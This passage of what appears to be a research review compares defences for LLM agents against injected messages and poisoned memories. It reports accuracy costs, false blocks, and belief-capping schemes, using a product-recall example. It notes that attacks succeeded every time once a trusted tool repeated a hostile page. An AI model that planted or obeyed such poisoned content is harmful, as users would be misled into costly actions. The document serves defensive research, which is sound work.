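| Defence | What it checks | Honest items blocked | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Each message, for eight patterns typical of injected instructions | 0% | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance | Whether each message came from the user | 0% | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Each message, using a language model | 0.4% | +4.7 | 1.5% |
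| Reranker | Each retrieved memory, using a language model | 2.2% | +0.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | Both messages and memories | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 4.5% |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy, but the experiment could have missed a loss of one or two points. For the reranker, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Bhowmik doesn't count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one message changes which memories the agent extracts later, and even the two defences that never blocked anything changed accuracy by up to 9 points in a single conversation.

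An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered the score by 4.4 points. That version used one model for the baseline and another for the reranker and the answers produced with it. Bhowmik later ran the missing comparison and found that the change of model explained 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 could have been due to chance.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect much of what the reranker withheld. The reranker dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions, because it judged the same memory again every time the agent retrieved it. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two should have been dropped. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those drops turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the agent usually had other memories that gave the answer. It would have no substitute for a recall notice that exists only once.

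None of these defences caps belief. The test of provenance also shows little about how much accuracy an agent loses by distrusting outside sources, since every message counted as the user's own. Karunanidhi tested the opposite extreme by marking the memories that held the answers to 120 questions as untrusted and planting no false ones. Without a defence, the agent answered 85.8% correctly. When the search ranked memories partly by trust, accuracy fell to 4.2%, and none of the marked memories reached the agent. The penalty for an untrusted source was more than half the maximum relevance score, so some trusted but less relevant memories always ranked above the marked ones.

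The agent usually admitted that it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but doesn't help the user. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with a tenth of its evidence on untrusted channels would lose about a tenth of the questions it could have answered. Singh's simulation, in which true corrections from a low-rated channel cut accuracy from 100% to 54%, is consistent with this. Guardrails on actions cause a similar loss when they block payments that the user authorised. Bhowmik cites a test in which false alarms from an injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69% to 41.5%.

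### Ways to lower the cost

A capped belief can be too weak to settle a question but strong enough to justify checking a second source. Suppose an agent starts with a one in a thousand probability that a heater is under recall, buying a recalled heater would cost the user $2,000, and checking takes $5 of the user's time. Before any warning, the expected loss is $2, so a check isn't worth it. With a cap of 10, one warning raises the probability to 1% and the expected loss to about $20, so the agent should check right away rather than wait for more documents. With a cap of 2, the expected loss rises only to $4, and the agent buys the heater without checking.

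Theory supports waiting for a second source, but only where one exists. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, describes monitors that watch several sensors, some of which an attacker may control. These monitors raise an alarm only after a chosen number of sensors have detected a change. If that number is larger than the number of hostile sensors, at least one honest sensor must have detected the change. But the alarm comes later, and it never comes if only one honest sensor can detect the change and the hostile ones don't report it. Evidence from agents is mixed. According to Karunanidhi, Louck reported that a memory with this kind of rule stopped every attack and lost no legitimate use. In the SAFE-Mem tests, Louck's system failed to recall at least 90% of what users had asked it to remember, though mostly because it withheld anything derived from outside material.

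An agent can also hold the belief provisionally. It saves the notice with its origin and full likelihood ratio, tells the user that one unconfirmed page reports a wider recall, and takes no irreversible step. If the source later proves reliable, the agent recalculates from the original ratio and has lost only time. This also avoids the coherence objection, because the agent can keep the uncapped probability as its belief and use the capped one only to decide how to act. The support for this approach is indirect. EB-MAS, which holds back updates it can't trace, blocked none of 219 legitimate ones. But storing a doubtful notice delays filtering until the agent reads it back, which Bhowmik's results suggest is risky. The reranker, which filtered at that stage, blocked honest items more than five times as often as the anomaly detector, which screened messages before the agent saved anything.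 It also dropped the same memories repeatedly, an average of 2.4 times for each one it distrusted. The two defences had different prompts and inputs, so the timing may not be the cause. Bhowmik proposes showing the reranker the question and the original message, which might prevent many of its mistakes, but he hasn't tested this.

Scaling the cap to the harm of an error would help most when the surprising document is a warning. If a needless pause costs the user $10 and a recalled heater costs $2,000, pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a recall exceeds about 0.5%, and a single warning with a cap of 10 is enough. Buying requires the agent to be 99.5% sure that no recall applies. An agent that starts out 10% sure and caps each source at 3 would need seven independent sources to get there. Shi and colleagues' proposal to divide trust by an action's danger has a similar aim. Nobody seems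 to have measured how much delay such scaling saves, and it also lets an attacker hold up any purchase with one forged warning.

Exempting verified channels from the cap helps most when a document appears in only one place. If the chance of a hostile notice on the regulator's site is one in 10,000, the earlier formula gives a ceiling of 10,000, and a single notice can raise a claim's probability from one in a thousand to 91%. Singh's results show that a high trust rating is both valuable and dangerous, because attacks succeeded every time once a trusted tool repeated a hostile page. A designer could limit that danger by exempting the regulator's site only for warnings. A recall notice would then count in full, but a notice lifting a recall would still need confirmation from another source.
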